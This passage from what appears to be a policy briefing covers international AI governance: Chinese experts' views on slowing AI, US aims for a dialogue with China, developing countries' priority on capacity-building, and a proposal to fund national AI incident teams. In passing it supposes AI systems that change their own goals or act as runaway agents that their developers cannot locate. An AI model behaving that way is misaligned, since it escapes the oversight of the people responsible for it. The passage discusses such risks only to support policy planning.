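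Recent Chinese statements suggest that officials and experts can reject a slowdown and still accept safety measures. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several Chinese experts opposed slowing AI down at a forum in Hong Kong in the week of 30 November 2026, after Altman and Amodei had published new calls for caution. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything but wanted limits on systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. His colleague Gong Ke proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. One panel of academics doesn't speak for Beijing, but the experts' position is compatible with an agreement on incidents.

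Bessent's position on the American side is similar. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists his aims for the dialogue, which include sharing good practice on testing advanced models and alerting each other directly about serious incidents. He also wants the United States to keep its lead. A briefer can work with both positions by focusing on failures that hurt the country that owns the system, such as an agent that its developer can't find, and leaving out speculation about who will dominate the world. It also helps to propose an alternative to building faster.

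### Will an agenda from a few rich countries win the rest?

Before the Geneva Dialogue, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building (help with skills, data and computing power) first, while most other groups put safety first. A researcher who arrives in New York with a paper only about extinction will be discussing a topic that most delegations rank second at best, though the submissions don't show that governments reject safety.

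Governments outside the United States and China have good reasons to be wary of strict rules on frontier AI. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. The United Nations Foundation puts Africa's share of AI research at around 2 per cent. Such rules may look to these governments like a way for the leaders to keep their lead, which is how some states see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

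How much other governments' support matters depends on the rule. Two governments with 90 per cent of the largest machines could agree on limits for training without consulting anyone, although companies might then move to data centres elsewhere. But they can't run a worldwide incident-reporting system by themselves, because an AI agent can enter a computer in any country. They also can't control who uses an open-weight model once people have copied it. The rest of the world has to take part in both efforts, and states do so more willingly when they have helped write the rules.

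In 2024 the United States led a UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI, and a few months later China led one on capacity-building. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and AI and has 24 signatories. A safety proposal tied to either country will have trouble winning support from the other and its partners.

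The best reply is to offer safety measures that also build capacity. A core group could offer to train and equip a small incident team in any country that wants one, and to give each team a contact at every large AI company and a share in a common testing laboratory. Kenya, for example, would gain skilled staff and warnings about attacks on its hospitals, and other countries would gain another team that might notice a runaway AI agent. If a team of five cost $1 million a year, teams in 50 countries would cost $50 million a year, which a few rich governments could fund more easily than a foundation could.

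Such a package won't satisfy a government that mainly wants its own data centres, and its sponsors may lose interest once they have to pay. It also does little about the most extreme risks, because a five-person team can't stop a laboratory abroad from building a dangerous system. But it gives more states a reason to stay in the discussion, and people who have dealt with small incidents will be better informed when someone proposes a treaty. Kenya, South Korea, El Salvador and Estonia have recently hosted or chaired meetings on the subject and would be natural partners. An institute that wants such a proposal considered in New York has until May 2027, and the delegations' governments will need to receive it well before then.
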